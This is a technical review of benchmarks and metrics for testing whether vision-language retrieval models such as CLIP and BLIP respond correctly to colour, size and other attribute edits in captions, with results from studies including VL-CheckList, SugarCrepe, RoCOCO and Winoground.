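| Acceptable alternative to the target | 23.3% |
| Details wrong | 54.4% |
| Colour wrong | 17.5% |
| Number of objects wrong | 11.7% |
| Action wrong | 7.8% |
| Size wrong | 6.1% |
| Kind of object wrong | 5.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a picture could be wrong in several ways. On average, people rated the wrong image 8.47 out of 10 for how well it matched the target, given the query. By contrast, in an automatic comparison of all 28,817 failures, the wrong image contained only about 22% of the kinds of objects in the target. Most of those objects presumably had nothing to do with the caption.

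The evaluators probably judged only about 103 pairs, since all the percentages except the one for size correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 103. With so few pairs, the true share of acceptable alternatives could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 32%. The order of the categories is still informative. The model nearly always found the right kind of object, and it got colours wrong about three times as often as object types.

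An earlier study, *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (Hu, Misra and van der Maaten, 2019), found an even higher share of acceptable answers. It examined 376 supposed errors by SCAN, then a leading retrieval system that compares words with image regions, and people judged 211 of them (56.1%) to be correct. The paper's supplement describes a slightly more lenient check, in which one expert looked at several wrongly ranked images per query and decided whether any fitted. That would explain part of the difference from the 23.3% in the Athens experiment.

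When several images fit the original query equally well, their order is more or less arbitrary. The target may rank first or fifth among them for reasons unrelated to the caption, and a tiny change in scores can reorder the group. This probably explains some of the rises and falls in rank after an edit.

### Whether images that fit the new query move up

After "red" is changed to "blue", it is better to check whether pictures of blue buses move up the ranking. A system can't pass this test by ignoring the change, and it won't fail after responding correctly just because the old target had a wide lead.

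Vo, Jiang and Hays (2019), in *Let's Transfer Transformations of Shared Semantic Representations*, used this kind of measure for a related task. Their system received a photograph and a word change, and had to find a photograph that differed from the original only in that change. For example, given a photograph of a dog running on a beach and the change "beach" to "street", it should return one of a dog running on a street. They trained the system by changing words in COCO captions, which is easy, and relied on the shared embedding space to transfer the effect to images.

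They tested it on a collection they built for the purpose. They wrote 112 simple captions, each combining elements such as a subject, an action and a background, and collected about 15 photographs for each. A result counts as correct only if the photograph belongs to the caption with the new word in it. The table shows the share of tests with at least one correct photograph in first place, in the top five and in the top ten:

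| Method | First place | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the original photograph, ignoring the word change | 0% | 12.9% | 21.9% |
| Add and subtract the embeddings of the two words | 20.5% | 59.5% | 75.0% |
| Search with the altered caption | 39.6% | 82.4% | 92.0% |

The first row shows the measure's advantage over Recall@1 for the old target. A model that ignores the edit scores zero for first place on the measure, but its Recall@1 is unchanged.

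The last row is the closest to an altered query in text-image retrieval. For 92% of the altered captions, the top ten results included at least one photograph that fitted the new wording. A fitting photograph came first for 39.6% of them, far above the roughly 1% expected from random guessing. The top-ten standard is fairly lenient, however, because each caption has about 15 correct photographs.

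The word changes in the test replaced subjects, actions and backgrounds, so these figures do not cover colour or size. Vo and colleagues also tried word changes on about 40,000 COCO photographs, but did not measure the results. They report that adjectives were difficult to replace. "Young", "small" and "big" were rare in the captions, while colours seemed more likely to work because they are visually distinctive. This is only an impression, but it agrees with the order of the effects in the Athens experiment.

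They give a good reason for not measuring success on those photographs. In a crowded scene, it isn't clear what should stay the same. If "beach" becomes "street", the dog should presumably remain, but perhaps not in the same pose, and the other people and objects may not matter. Attribute edits are less ambiguous, since "a large blue bus" specifies fairly exactly how the picture should differ from one of a large red bus.

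Hu and colleagues designed a simpler task that could remove the remaining ambiguity. In BISON (Binary Image Selection), a system receives a query and two similar photographs, and must choose the photograph that fits the query. Two people had to confirm each example, and 54,253 examples remained. SCAN chose correctly 85.9% of the time. One of its errors was on a query about people sitting in blue chairs, where it apparently gave too little weight to the colour.

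In a study that preceded the Athens work, Hu and colleagues also altered the queries. They added "not" to the first verb, replaced a noun or verb with a synonym or a more general word, and shuffled or reversed the words. They counted how often the system switched to the other photograph. Negating the query changed few choices, and word order had little effect on SCAN. Hu and colleagues didn't test antonym, colour or size substitutions.

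Counting switches has the same weakness as counting rank changes, because an altered query may fit neither photograph. The tester can avoid this by picking a second photograph that matches the altered query. For "a large dog" and "a small dog", the two candidates would be a photograph of each, like the pairs that Schiappa and colleagues collected from COCO. A system that ignores the adjective will rank the same photograph first both times, so it will get one query right and one wrong, and will score zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct.

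A tester with a full gallery can apply the same idea to the top ten results. If the images have attribute labels, as they do in Visual Genome, the tester only needs to count the pictures of blue buses before and after the edit. An increase from one to seven would be good evidence that the new colour word affected the search as intended, whatever happened to the original target. Because the labels are incomplete, someone also needs to check the pictures without a colour label by eye.

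### The 2025 experiment and its per-word measure

Lymperaiou and Stamou corrected the dilution problem in their follow-up, although they don't describe it in those terms. They tested 22 sentence models, which matched one caption of a Flickr photograph to the other four, and CLIP, which matched captions to photographs and photographs to captions. This is the first of the two Athens experiments in which a model compares altered text with images.

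Their name for the effect per word is the Average Contrastive Effect, or ACE. As a formula, it is

ACE = (|o − o*| / o) / n × 100,000

Here o is Recall@1 with the original queries, o* is Recall@1 with the altered ones, and n is the number of words the program changed across all queries. For example, if Recall@1 falls from 50% to 45% after the program changes 4,000 words, the relative change is 0.1, and ACE is 0.1/4,000 × 100,000 = 2.5.

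Dividing by n keeps an edit from looking weak just because few captions contain a suitable word. If one colour edit has the same effect as one size edit, the two get about the same score even when colour words are much more common.

These are the lowest, median and highest scores for the 22 sentence models:

| Edit | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, full list | 2.24 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
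| Colour, dataset only | 2.45 | 3.14 | 4.62 |
| Antonym | 1.32 | 2.99 | 7.64 |
| Size | 0.42 | 1.22 | 1.76 |
| Deleting every adjective | 1.40 | 1.74 | 2.10 |

Size is the weakest of the four substitutions. The highest size score from any model is below the lowest colour score. Size also came last in the 2022 experiment, so the result holds for two collections of text and many models.

Replacing a colour affects recall considerably more than deleting an average adjective. The extra effect suggests that the wrong colour itself lowers the match, in addition to the loss of the original word. Replacing a size word has less effect than deleting an average adjective, so the models may treat "small" as only slightly different from "large". Because the deletion scores cover all kinds of adjectives, a cleaner test would delete the same colour and size words that the program replaced.

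Poor edits, such as changing "little girl" to "big girl", may partly explain the low size scores. The other four captions also often omit size, and then the new word doesn't contradict them. The scores are better evidence that this test has little effect than that sentence models can't distinguish sizes.

### Weaknesses of the per-word measure

ACE uses the absolute value of the change, so an edit that raises Recall@1 from 50% to 55% gets the same score as one that lowers it from 50% to 45%. Since harmless and meaningless edits can both improve retrieval, the result should include the direction of the change.

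The measure also assumes that effects add up. Recall can't fall by more than 100%, so when a program changes many words in each caption, the later changes have less recall left to remove. For nq-distilbert, one of the sentence models, deleting one noun per caption gives an ACE of 5.86, while deleting all the nouns gives 3.51. Deleting all of them surely lowers recall more in total, but the effect per word looks smaller.

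Dividing by o favours models with low original scores. A loss of two points is a relative change of 4% for a model with a Recall@1 of 50%, but 10% for a model with a Recall@1 of 20%. The second model then seems two and a half times as sensitive, even though the edit removed the same number of targets from first place.

The paper's formula also averages the relative change, which is confusing because Recall@1 is already an average over all queries. The average can't be over individual queries, because Recall@1 for one query is either 0 or 1, and the formula would divide by zero whenever the original query failed.

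ACE also depends on the size of the dataset. If the number of captions doubles and all else is equal, the relative change in recall stays the same, but the program alters twice as many words, which halves ACE. Scores from different datasets therefore can't be compared.

If each altered query in the 2022 Athens test had one colour word, ACE would be (0.79/15.31)/16,007 × 100,000, or about 0.3. The median ACE in the 2025 Athens test is about 3. Much of this gap comes from the number of queries, so it doesn't show that the later models were almost ten times as sensitive to colour.

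Lymperaiou and Stamou don't say how many captions they used, but their results imply at most about 9,000. Recall can't fall by more than 100%, so an ACE of 3.51 for deleting all nouns means there were at most 100,000/3.51, or about 28,500, nouns to delete, and the captions averaged 3.18 nouns each. They cite Flickr30k, which has 31,783 images, so they must have used part of it or the smaller Flickr8k collection. With 9,000 captions, the median colour score would mean that changing one colour word in every caption reduces the number of captions whose correct image ranks first by about 27%. For a size word, the figure would be about 11%. Both percentages would be lower with fewer captions.

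T5-gtr-base and paraphrase-MiniLM-L12 are different models, but six of their seven scores for edits to all the adjectives agree to the second decimal, including the lowest size score of 0.42. Their scores for edits to prepositions are identical. One model's results were probably copied into the other's row by mistake, so the experiment may cover only 21 models. This doesn't change the order of colour and size.

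### Colour edits in CLIP

The results for CLIP are presented as a chart with a description. Colour edits were among the most influential, whether CLIP was searching for photographs or for captions. Only a few other edits had comparable effects. One of these, replacing verbs with more specific ones, had the largest effect of all when CLIP searched for captions and the second largest when it searched for photographs. Changes to prepositions had little effect in either direction. Lymperaiou and Stamou don't comment on size edits in CLIP, so the weak effect of size is established only for the sentence models.

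They found that colour edits had more effect on CLIP than on the sentence models, and suggest this is because text alone lacks some visual information. A simple version of that explanation is convincing. If one caption mentions a red jacket, the photograph's other four captions may not mention its colour, in which case nothing in them conflicts with "a blue jacket". The photograph always shows the colour, so an image model has evidence against the altered query that a sentence model may lack.

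CLIP and the sentence models start from different levels of recall, and ACE divides by that level, so it is safer to compare the order of edits within CLIP than the size of the scores across models. A stronger effect of colour in CLIP would show most clearly if colour ranked higher relative to CLIP's own scores for nouns and verbs, which is mainly how Lymperaiou and Stamou describe it.

Measurements inside CLIP's text network show the same pattern. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares the network's internal representation of a caption before and after an edit, for 2,400 colour changes and 1,491 changes to a relation between objects. In the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, the average cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.943 for colours (an angle of about 19 degrees) and 0.992 for relations (about 7 degrees). Halfway through the network, the similarity is about 0.997 for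 both kinds of edit, so nearly all of the difference caused by colour edits develops in the later layers.

A larger angle allows a larger change in the ranking, which fits the strong effect of colour edits and the weak effect of prepositions. But the angle measures only how far the caption's representation has moved. Changing "red" to "blue" could lower the old target's rank by moving the query away from pictures of red buses, without bringing it any closer to pictures of blue ones.

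## Whether models prefer the true caption to an altered one

If the target image scores far above the others, it can still rank first even when the new word lowers its score. Comparing the true and altered captions directly avoids this problem. For example, a tester can check whether the model scores a photograph of a large red bus higher with "a large red bus" than with "a large blue bus".

Researchers do this in three ways, and random guessing gives a different result in each:

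| Design | What counts as a success | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One image, two captions | The true caption scores higher | 50% |
| Two images, two captions | Each caption goes with its own image | 25% or 16.7%, depending on the measure |
| Altered captions added to a gallery | A true caption ranks first among thousands | almost 0% |

### One image and two captions

The first design is the simplest, and Samin and colleagues used it for colour in *ColorFoil*. But it counts a margin of 0.001 as much as a margin of 0.1, so a model can do well even if its scores barely respond to the edit. Such a small response might never change the results of a search.

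Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *VL-CheckList*, applied the design to several types of attribute. They took attribute labels from Visual Genome and a similar collection called VAW, and replaced each attribute with a random one of the same type, such as "metal" with "wood" or "dry" with "wet". They corrected some unsuitable pairs by hand. These are the results for seven models, all from 2022 or earlier:

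| Model | Colour | Material | State | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 86.5% | 86.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| ALBEF | 84.2% | 87.3% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| TCL | 83.0% | 85.2% | 73.1% | 63.5% |
| LXMERT | 81.9% | 82.2% | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| UNITER | 76.2% | 75.8% | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 73.6% | 63.7% | 65.2% |
| OSCAR | 68.8% | 58.3% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 78.4% | 68.3% | 65.1% |

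Every model did better on colour than on size, which agrees with the two Athens experiments. OSCAR's result for size is barely better than guessing.

Zhao and colleagues blame the low size scores mainly on the subjectivity of size words, and the table supports this explanation. ViLT, which processes text and image together, beats CLIP, the only dual encoder in the table, by 13.6 points on colour but by only 6.2 on size. If the main problem were matching the adjective to the right part of the image, joint processing should have helped with size about as much as with colour. It helps less if people disagree about which objects are large, and no model can reach 100% on captions that people would dispute.

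Accuracy also depends on the size of the object in the picture, whichever attribute the caption mentions. Zhao and colleagues counted an object as small if its bounding box covered at most 1,024 pixels (32 by 32) and as large if it covered more than 9,216 (96 by 96). CLIP's accuracy on attributes was 69.3% for large objects and 61.3% for small ones. ALBEF's fell further, from 86.7% to 71.1%. Changing the colour of a distant car in the caption therefore partly tests whether the model can detect the car.

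### Two images and two captions

In the second design, each item has two images and a caption for each, like the pairs of small and large dogs that Schiappa and colleagues used in Probe-C. Call the texts p₁ and p₂, their images x₁ and x₂, and the model's score for a text and an image f(p, x). Three measures then apply to each item:

- The text score is 1 if f(p₁, x₁) > f(p₂, x₁) and f(p₂, x₂) > f(p₁, x₂). The model has chosen the right text for both images.
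- The image score is 1 if f(p₁, x₁) > f(p₁, x₂) and f(p₂, x₂) > f(p₂, x₁). The model has chosen the right image for both texts.
- The group score is 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1.

Each score is otherwise 0, and the published figures are averages over all items. The text and image scores can differ, as these invented numbers show:

| | Photograph of a small dog | Photograph of a large dog |
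|---|---|---|
| "a small dog" | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| "a large dog" | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The model chooses the right text for both photographs (0.30 > 0.28 and 0.25 > 0.22), so the text score is 1. But a search for "a large dog" returns the small dog, because 0.28 is higher than 0.25, so the image score and the group score are 0. The first photograph may show its dog more clearly and so match any caption about dogs better. The image score is the relevant one for someone searching for pictures. Schiappa and colleagues found that models were typically better at choosing a text for an image than an image for a text.

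With random scores, each of the two comparisons in the text score succeeds half the time, so both succeed a quarter of the time. The same is true of the image score. For the group score, the two matching pairs must have the two highest of the four scores. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

For a dual encoder, a little algebra shows what these scores require. Let t₁ and t₂ be the text embeddings and v₁ and v₂ the image embeddings, all scaled to length 1, so that each score is a dot product. If either the text score or the image score is 1, the two matching scores must add up to more than the two mismatched ones, which is the same as

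(t₁ − t₂) · (v₁ − v₂) > 0

The text embedding must therefore change from "a large dog" to "a small dog" in roughly the same direction as the image embedding changes from the large dog to the small one. A large change in an unrelated direction fails this condition, so the crossed design is a better test of meaning than the size of a drop in rank.

Schiappa and colleagues tested ten models on items that differ in an attribute and items that differ in the object, such as two photographs of small things with the texts "a small dog" and "a small car". Eight of the models did about twice as well on average when the object changed as when the attribute did. The exceptions were BridgeTower and BLIP2.

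Guessing gives 25% on the text and image scores, so a ratio of two between scores can understate the difference. A model that scored 80% on objects and 40% on attributes would be 55 points above guessing on objects but only 15 on attributes. However, some of the gap may come from the photographs, since people can easily tell a dog from a car but may disagree about which dogs are small.

Schiappa and colleagues also sorted the attributes into 11 categories. The models did best on material and pattern and worst on visibility. Versions of CLIP with a convolutional image network, an older design that builds up a picture from small local patches, were better at material, pattern and texture. Versions with a transformer, which relates all parts of the picture to each other, were better at colour and shape. Two models can therefore have similar averages over all attributes even when one is good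 at colours and the other at materials.

### Altered captions in a full gallery

In the third design, the query is a photograph and the gallery consists of captions, the reverse of most of the earlier experiments. The tester adds altered captions to the gallery, and a model succeeds if it ranks one of the photograph's true captions first. This is the hardest of the three designs because the true caption has to rank above both the altered captions and thousands of unrelated ones.

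*Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples* (Shi, Mao and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. The researchers took 1,000 COCO photographs with their 5,000 captions and added 300 altered captions for each photograph, 60 for each true one. They made these by replacing nouns, numbers and prepositions or swapping noun phrases. For instance, "A person feeding a cat with a banana" became "A person feeding five cats with a banana". They used WordNet to avoid replacements that would leave the caption true, such as "animal" for "cat".

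Recall@1 for VSE++, a leading model at the time, fell from 55.7% to 35.6%. A model that always found the right scene but ignored the edits would be right only about 1.6% of the time, because it would be choosing among 305 nearly equal captions, 5 of them true. VSE++ must therefore have rejected most of the altered captions. VSE-C, a version trained on altered captions, fell only from 50.2% to 47.4%. None of the edits that Shi and colleagues made, however, changed a colour or a size.

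Park, Um and colleagues (2023), in *RoCOCO*, used a larger gallery and fewer altered captions per photograph. They doubled a gallery of 25,000 COCO captions by adding an altered copy of each. They did this four times, with different kinds of replacement for one noun. "Umbrella", for example, could become a random word from a large vocabulary, a word from the same category ("rope"), a word from another category ("pizza") or a word connected with danger ("gun"). This table gives Recall@1 for four of their fourteen models:

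| Model | Original gallery | Random word | Same category | Other category | Danger word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, fine-tuned on COCO | 81.9% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 69.2% | 67.8% |
| BLIP, not fine-tuned | 70.5% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| VSE∞ | 66.1% | 37.5% | 48.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.0% | 39.9% | 40.9% | 42.7% | 46.5% |

In the best-known result, BLIP, a model that combines separate encoders with joint processing, fell from 81.9% to 64.5% when the replacements were random words. Random words lowered the scores of all four models in the table the most. With the other three kinds of replacement, BLIP scored between 67.8% and 69.2%.

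A model that ignored the changed word would score the true caption and its altered copy equally, so the altered copy would rank above the true caption half the time and Recall@1 would halve. Fine-tuned BLIP lost only 21% of its original Recall@1, so it usually told the two captions apart. BLIP without fine-tuning lost 50% with random words, as one would expect if the new word had no effect.

Two features of *RoCOCO* limit what it can show about attributes. It replaces only nouns, and it picks the nouns that are easiest to miss. Park and colleagues removed each word w from a caption C and measured how much the caption's embedding changed:

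influence(w) = 1 − cos(f(C), f(C without w))

If the cosine is 0.98, the influence is 0.02. They calculated the influence for four models, including BLIP, CLIP and VSE∞, and replaced the noun that had the least influence in most of them. This is much closer to a real attack than the fixed rules of Lymperaiou and colleagues, and the results are closer to a worst case than to an average for nouns. The design would work just as well for adjectives. A tester could add "a large blue bus" for every "a large red bus" and count how often the altered caption scores higher.

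Park and colleagues present the test as a model of manipulated search results. On a platform where anyone can upload content, a malicious user could add altered captions that the search system might return instead of the real ones. In one of their examples, changing "umbrella" to "gun" produced a caption that BLIP ranked above all the true ones. They also mention military uses, where a system might mistake a civilian for a threat.

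The danger to users is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't measure how likely it is, so the drop in recall is better evidence about the models than about that risk. An attacker would have to know roughly what a photograph shows and be able to add text to the collection. The benchmark also pairs every true caption with an altered one, which an attacker could hardly do on a large platform.

### Choosing the right caption without the picture

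A model can succeed in the first and third designs without comparing the caption with the picture. If it always chooses the more natural sentence, it will reject "a purple dog on a sofa" even without the photograph.

To measure this, a tester can give the captions to a model that has no access to the images. If it does better than guessing, the captions themselves contain clues. Dönmez and colleagues did this repeatedly while they were building their collection. They trained a text-only language model to judge whether a single caption was true or altered, for which guessing gives 50%, and then changed their rules to make its task harder:

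| Rule for choosing the replacement | Accuracy without the image |
|---|---|
| Any word of the same kind from the same scene | about 70% |
| Only words from a table of suitable candidates | about 66% |
| The same, but choosing common words more often than rare ones | about 58% |
| Only combinations that people had used in the scene descriptions | about 57% |

The first rule produced phrases like "a purple dog" and "the man is eating a couch". The second removed many of these, but accuracy fell by only about four points. The third rule helped more, because rare words turn up far too often in the altered captions when a program gives every candidate the same chance.

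Suppose 5 of 1,000 true captions contain "purple", but 100 of 1,000 altered captions do. A model that labels every caption containing "purple" as altered will be right 100 times out of 105, even if every phrase is as sensible as "a purple shirt". Checking each caption for plausibility can't remove this clue, because it comes from how often the word appears in each set of captions. The tester has to make the replacement words about as common in the altered captions as in the true ones.

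Even under the last rule, the text-only model was right about 62% of the time on simple attribute captions, compared with about 57% on all types. Changes to attributes seem harder than average to disguise. On the test captions that people wrote, the model's accuracy was 55.9% for attributes and 53.1% overall.

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in widely used tests. They used two text-only models, one that checks grammar and one, called Vera, that estimates whether a statement makes sense. On the attribute captions of *VL-CheckList*, Vera chose the true caption 74.0% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the best of 17 CLIP models. The altered captions in that benchmark included "Sheep is hardwood" and "Empty zebras". The grammar model scored 52.4%, which suggests that the altered captions were mainly implausible rather than ungrammatical. On nine of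 the ten tests they examined, a text-only model beat every CLIP model.

They fairly conclude that these tests don't measure what they are supposed to. But Vera's score doesn't show that CLIP uses the same clue. If CLIP had relied on it fully, it would have scored at least as high as Vera. In the *RoCOCO* experiment, random words misled the models most often, although they make the strangest sentences and a model that preferred natural sentences would have rejected them easily. A high text-only score is a reason to distrust a model's successes on a test. To find out whether a model uses the clue, the tester has to try the model on captions without the clue or replace the image with a blank one.

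ViLT, ALBEF, TCL and LXMERT all scored between 77% and 81% on the *VL-CheckList* attributes, higher than Vera. If the test items were the same, a preference for sensible sentences can't fully explain their results, though it may explain a good part of them.

The crossed design avoids this problem. A model that ignores the images and always prefers "a small dog" to "a large dog" will choose the same text for both photographs and be wrong about one of them, so its text score is zero. The high scores for material in Probe-C are therefore more convincing than those in *VL-CheckList*, where a model could reject an implausible caption such as "a hardwood sheep" without looking at the picture.

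### How *SugarCrepe* removes the clues

Hsieh and colleagues built a new benchmark of the first type, with one image and two captions, in three stages.

1. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite COCO captions. For attributes, it had to list the adjectives, pick one and replace it so that the scene became as different as possible while the sentence stayed grammatical and sensible. "A blue bike parked on a side walk" became "a red bike parked on a side walk".
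2. They compared the altered captions with the photographs and removed those that were still true.
3. They discarded further items until neither of the two text-only models could do better than guessing.

The third stage balances the items so that choosing the more plausible caption is right half the time. It places each item in a grid of 100 by 100 cells, according to how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the true caption is than the altered one. Each cell has a mirror image, in which the altered caption has the advantage by the same amounts. If one cell holds 80 items and its mirror image holds 30, the stage keeps all 30 and a random 30 of the 80.

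The result is 7,512 items, of which 788 replace an attribute. On those 788, Vera scores 49.6% and the grammar model 50.0%. The 13 CLIP models from OpenAI and LAION, an open research group, score between 79.2% and 88.1%, and people score 99%.

OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 80.1% on the attributes of *SugarCrepe* but only 68.8% on those of *VL-CheckList*, which is surprising because *SugarCrepe* offers fewer clues to the answer. The model probably did worse on *VL-CheckList* because that test has other faults that lower its score. Many of the captions describe small regions of a picture, and a caption may still be true after a random replacement. Poor captions can therefore make a test too hard for a model that uses the image, even if they also make it too easy for a text-only model.

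Having ChatGPT rewrite the captions made less difference for replacements than for other edits. When people compared its replacements with rule-made ones for common sense, they preferred ChatGPT's in 29% of cases and the rule-made ones in 11%, and saw no difference in 60%. When the edit swapped two parts of the sentence, they preferred ChatGPT's version in 68% of cases and the rule-made one in 4%. A simple program that changes one adjective can therefore produce decent captions most of the time, if someone removes implausible ones, such as a caption describing a purple dog.

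Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the balancing covers only the two clues they measured. A model could still pass by learning which words ChatGPT tends to choose as replacements. It could also pass by giving any reworded caption a lower score, so *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) adds reworded captions that are still true.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

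Models are still tested on *SugarCrepe*, so its scores can be used to compare older and newer ones. Many of the newer ones are built from multimodal language models rather than from CLIP. A multimodal language model accepts images and text together and answers in words. Developers train it further to produce embeddings, so that it works like a dual encoder.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMCLIP*, tested one of these, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, and it chose the true caption for 89.3% of the replaced attributes. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) gives 89.5% for DAC-LLM, one of the strongest versions of CLIP in its comparison. The table sets these beside two older models and adds the items in which two attributes change places:

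| Model | Attribute replaced | Attributes exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 80.1% | 64.0% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (LAION) | 88.1% | 74.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 89.3% | 75.1% |
| People | 99% | 100% |

The last three models score about the same on replaced attributes. With 788 items, each score is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so a difference of 1.4 points may be due to chance. Hsieh and colleagues had already tested the LAION model in 2023, and the two scores reported in 2026 are hardly better. A model with 89.3% accuracy gets about 84 items wrong, while people get about 8 wrong. Exchanged attributes remain much harder than replaced ones, as exchanged colours were in *Auto-Comp*.

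Multimodal language models do much better when the tester simply asks them. Kim and colleagues showed each model the image and both captions, labelled A and B, and asked which one was correct. They asked twice, with the captions in both orders, because some models favour a position. LLaVA-1.6, for example, was right 95.6% of the time when the true caption came first and 74.3% when it came second. These are the average scores over all the types of edit in *SugarCrepe*, for three models and the embedding models built on them:

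| Language model | Asked directly | Its embedding version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 85.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 92.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 94.5% | 83.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that training a model to produce embeddings makes it less sensitive to how words combine. That may be true, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. A model that receives both captions at once can compare them, find that only "red" and "blue" differ, and check that detail in the picture. An embedding model has to represent each caption without any indication of which word was changed. A fairer comparison would give the original model one caption at a time, ask whether it is true of the image, and compare the probabilities of "yes".

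The loss also varies between embedding models. It is 19.5 points for Qwen2-VL-2B and 11.5 for its successor. *From Generator to Embedder* (2025), which also starts from Qwen2-VL-2B, reports competitive or better results on replaced and exchanged attributes with 0.8 million training pairs, compared with more than 8 million for larger models. The choice of training data and method evidently matters a lot.

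*Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) replaces the images with written descriptions and searches those, much as the Athens group did in 2022, so it can't use a colour that a description leaves out. Further training raised its accuracy on swapped attributes by 22.7 points, compared with an average of 7.2 points.

Some of the newer scores may be too high, because *SugarCrepe* takes its images and true captions from COCO, which many developers use to train their models. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that knowledge from the training data may leak into the test. A model might favour the original caption over ChatGPT's version simply because it has learned the style of COCO captions.

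Like cross-attention models, language models are too slow to check every picture in a large gallery, and the embedding models that are fast enough still get about one replaced attribute in nine wrong. Kim and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by training a small CLIP model to match a language model's internal representations. Its average on *SugarCrepe* rose from 59.7% to about 72%, still well below the 94.5% of Qwen3-VL-2B. A search system can also use the language model only to re-order a short list, as many do with cross-attention models.

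The *SugarCrepe* figures don't show whether size is still harder than colour, because they combine all attributes in one score. A tester could find out by sorting the 788 items by type, which would take an afternoon. But the groups would be small. If 100 items concerned size, a score of 85% would be uncertain by about seven points either way, so only a large gap between colour and size would be convincing.

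## What replacing one word cannot test

A program that takes its replacements from a dictionary or a word list can edit only captions that contain a suitable word. In the 2022 Athens experiment, this excluded more than half of the queries from the colour test and more than two thirds from the size test. Because the program changes only one word, it can't keep the rest of the caption consistent with the change. Its edits also don't show whether a model connects each attribute to the right object.

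### Captions and attributes that the program skips

The caption "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" has no adjective to replace, so the test skips it, even if the photograph shows a bright red board. Skipping such captions may also make the test easier, because people probably mention a colour or size more often when it is striking.

Nouns carry attributes too. A puppy is a young dog, a toddler is a young child and a skyscraper is a tall building. No single word means the opposite of "puppy", so a tester who wants to change the age in "a puppy on a sofa" has to write "an old dog on a sofa". A program that looks only for adjectives won't make this change.

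Whole phrases can also express size or age, as in "a pumpkin the size of a house" or "a man in his eighties". Changing "house" to "walnut" would make the huge pumpkin tiny, but "walnut" is not an antonym of "house", and a program would need information about the size of both things to make the change.

### When one attribute implies another

Suppose the caption is "an old man with white hair and a walking stick". Replacing "old" gives "a young man with white hair and a walking stick", which is grammatical but odd, because the hair and the stick still suggest an old man. They also still match the photograph. If the photograph keeps its rank, the model may have ignored "young", or it may have given reasonable weight to the other clues.

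Some edits produce a sentence that no photograph could match, so there is no correct image to retrieve. For example, changing "wet" to "dry" in "a wet dog dripping on the floor" gives "a dry dog dripping on the floor".

A person would repair the first example by writing "a young man with brown hair and a backpack". This changes the man's age consistently but replaces several words, so a drop in rank no longer shows how the model handles "old". The tester has to choose between testing the word and testing the idea of age, because a consistent sentence often can't test both.

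### Which object the attribute belongs to

A more serious gap concerns captions with two objects. Take a very crude model that represents "red cup, blue plate" by the average of its word vectors:

e = (v_red + v_cup + v_blue + v_plate) / 4

A model might represent the caption "red cup, blue plate" by e, the average of its four word vectors. Replacing "red" with "yellow" changes e by (v_yellow − v_red)/4, so this model can detect the substitution. Swapping the colours to give "blue cup, red plate" leaves e unchanged, because the average contains the same four vectors. The model could therefore pass every substitution test without representing which object is red, an ability researchers call attribute binding.

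CLIP is less crude because it takes word order into account, but it has a similar weakness. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, a 2025 study of CLIP's internal workings, paired the text "a green square" with a picture of a red square and a green circle. CLIP's attention was split between the two shapes, although neither was a green square. *ABE-CLIP* (2025), which proposes a way to improve binding without retraining, describes a similar error in which "red" attaches to a cylinder instead of a cube.

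The best-known test of this kind is Winoground, a benchmark from 2022 with 400 items. Each has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog". It uses the text, image and group scores that also apply to pairs of small and large dogs. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, compared four types of model:

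| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| BLIP | 48.5% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 45.3% | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

Guessing gives a group score of one in six, or 16.7%, so CLIP's 9.0% is well below guessing. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proves a general formula that confirms this figure. Bhattacharya gives 6.3%, which would put CLIP slightly above guessing, but that calculation wrongly treats the text and image scores as independent.

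A model that barely distinguishes the two captions can do worse than guessing, because the photograph that scores higher with one caption usually scores higher with the other too. When that happens, the image score for the item is zero.

Multimodal language models do far better than dual encoders. Zhu and colleagues report a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and 10.25% for SigLIP-B16, a dual encoder. Newer language models may well score higher.

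Zhu and colleagues consider the group score too strict. Their alternative counts an item as correct if the two right pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. GPT-4.1 reaches 91.4% under this rule, which they present as the first result above human performance. The comparison is unfair because guessing scores 50% under the new rule, while the human score of 85.5% comes from the stricter one. The new rule also requires each caption to belong to exactly one of two images, which may not hold for a search system's gallery. It is still useful for finding weak signals. SigLIP-B16 scores 67%, so its embeddings contain some information about how the words combine, though usually too little to put the right image first.

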